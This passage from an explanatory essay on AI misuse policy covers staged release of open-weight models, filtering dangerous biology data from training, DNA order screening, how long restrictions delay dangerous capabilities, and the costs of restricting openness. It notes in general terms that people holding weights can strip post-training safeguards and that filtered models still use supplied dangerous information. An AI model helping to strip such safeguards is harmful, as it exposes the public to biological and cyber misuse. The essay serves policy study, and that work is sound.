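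*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) offers a rule for when a developer should stop withholding a model. The developer compares the danger a release would create with the harm society could absorb at the time, so the same model might be too risky to publish one year and acceptable the next. The length of the delay would therefore depend on progress on defences. However, a developer who follows the rule can't make others wait, and the delay ends when anyone publishes an equally capable model.

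### Filtering what an open model learns

People who have a model's weights can often remove the safeguards added after training. A developer who plans to publish weights can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Anderljung and Hazell give two early examples from image generation: OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the data for DALL-E 2, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual content.

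*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language models by training them without texts relevant to biological threats. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models with conventional safeguards did, and the filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so filtering gives little protection against a person who already has the right documents.

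Filtering also can't change models that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and concluded that preventing their spread was generally not feasible. Filtering is better suited to biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few users need it. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease. Filtering is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because programmers need the same knowledge to fix a weakness as attackers need to find it.

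### Screening DNA orders

A DNA supplier that screens orders checks the customer and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. An AI model can't supply the DNA itself, so this barrier doesn't erode as computing gets cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about restricting AI, but all favour some form of screening.

It also scores well on Anderljung and Hazell's formula because it hinders little legitimate research. Few customers have reason to order the genes of a dangerous virus, and those who do can usually show that they work for a recognised laboratory.

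The main weakness of screening is that a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. The experts who forecast a much lower risk of an epidemic with safeguards assumed both compulsory screening and closed weights, so their estimate doesn't show how much screening would achieve alone. Screening also wouldn't stop an insider who already has the organism, like the anthrax specialist the FBI blamed for the 2001 letters.

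Some other misuses have a similar step that AI doesn't make easier. A fraudster must receive the money, and a bank can delay a suspicious transfer. Anderljung and Hazell mention an American law under which cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Fake sexual images have no such step, since a pupil can make one and send it to classmates without ordering anything or moving any money.

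### When the defence takes 24 months

Suppose a dangerous capability spreads seven months after a frontier model first shows it, and a defence takes 24 months to build. If work on the defence begins when the capability appears, people will be exposed for 17 months. To prevent this, restrictions would have to make the capability take more than three times as long to spread.

Making computing expensive enough to achieve this would be difficult. If training costs fall sixfold a year, computing would have to cost about 13 times as much to delay a developer with a fixed budget by 17 months. If they fall 2.5-fold a year, it would have to cost almost four times as much. The table gives generous estimates for more realistic measures.

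| Measure | Extra delay | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 1 month | Defenders get the whole period |
| Doubling the price of training | 5 to 9 months | Costs fall 6-fold or 2.5-fold a year, and budgets don't grow |
| Cutting Moonshot off from overseas chips | About 6 months | Nobody else publishes a comparable model |

These add up to 16 months at most. The real total would be lower, because the last two measures both limit the computing a developer can use, and a well-funded developer could pay the higher price. The example already includes the seven months from withholding weights.

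A shorter delay can still prevent much of the harm. Suppose protection grows evenly over the 24 months, as it might if hospitals upgraded their computers one at a time, and attacks arrive at a steady rate once the capability has spread. A six-month delay would then prevent 58% of the harm expected before the defence was complete, because it removes the months when the fewest hospitals are protected. If the defence protects nobody until it is finished, like a new vaccine, the same delay would prevent only 35%.

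Starting earlier is often easier than lengthening the delay. Defenders who began 17 months before the capability appeared would need no extra delay, and those who began a year before would need five months of it. Experts have misjudged such dates by years, so it makes sense to start with defences that are useful whenever the capability arrives. Masks and disease monitoring also help against natural epidemics, and replacing a hospital's outdated software also protects it against ordinary criminals.

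If the defence takes only three months, the existing seven months are enough, provided people use them. The same restriction can therefore be adequate for a browser company but not for a country preparing for a pandemic.

### The costs on each side

Restrictions on open models take away benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues write that researchers need access to weights for much of their work on how models behave and fail. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a single flaw can affect all users. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Windows.

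Enforcing limits on AI training requires more surveillance as the hardware needed shrinks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. Two would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ calculations, which only a few companies could attempt. The strictest would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ and license or monitor anyone with more than 16 H100 chips. Karpathy's $73 copy of GPT-2 used eight of these chips, and renting 16 at the same rate would cost just under $50 an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to watch universities and small companies as well as the largest laboratories.

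Restrictions can also hinder defenders. A model that refuses to look for software weaknesses can't help a hospital find them in its own systems, while a determined attacker may train or obtain another model. The worldwide ban on Mythos in June 2026 presumably stopped some organisations from using it to repair their systems.

Governments have made this kind of mistake before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people have sometimes accepted more government power in response to a dangerous technology, such as more FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

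Openness can also do harm, often to people who had no part in the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that misuse outside monitored services is harder to prevent and trace. A developer who delays can still publish later, but can't take a model back once it is published. This favours a short delay whenever a new capability might cause severe harm and a defence is within reach. It is a much weaker argument for permanent secrecy, because others will probably publish something similar, and withholding the model also keeps it from people with good uses for it.

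Undressing apps are an easier case because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for them, so banning them has almost no downside for society beyond the work of enforcement. Even a ban that determined users can evade may be worthwhile if it keeps the apps from some of the pupils who would otherwise discover them through advertisements.
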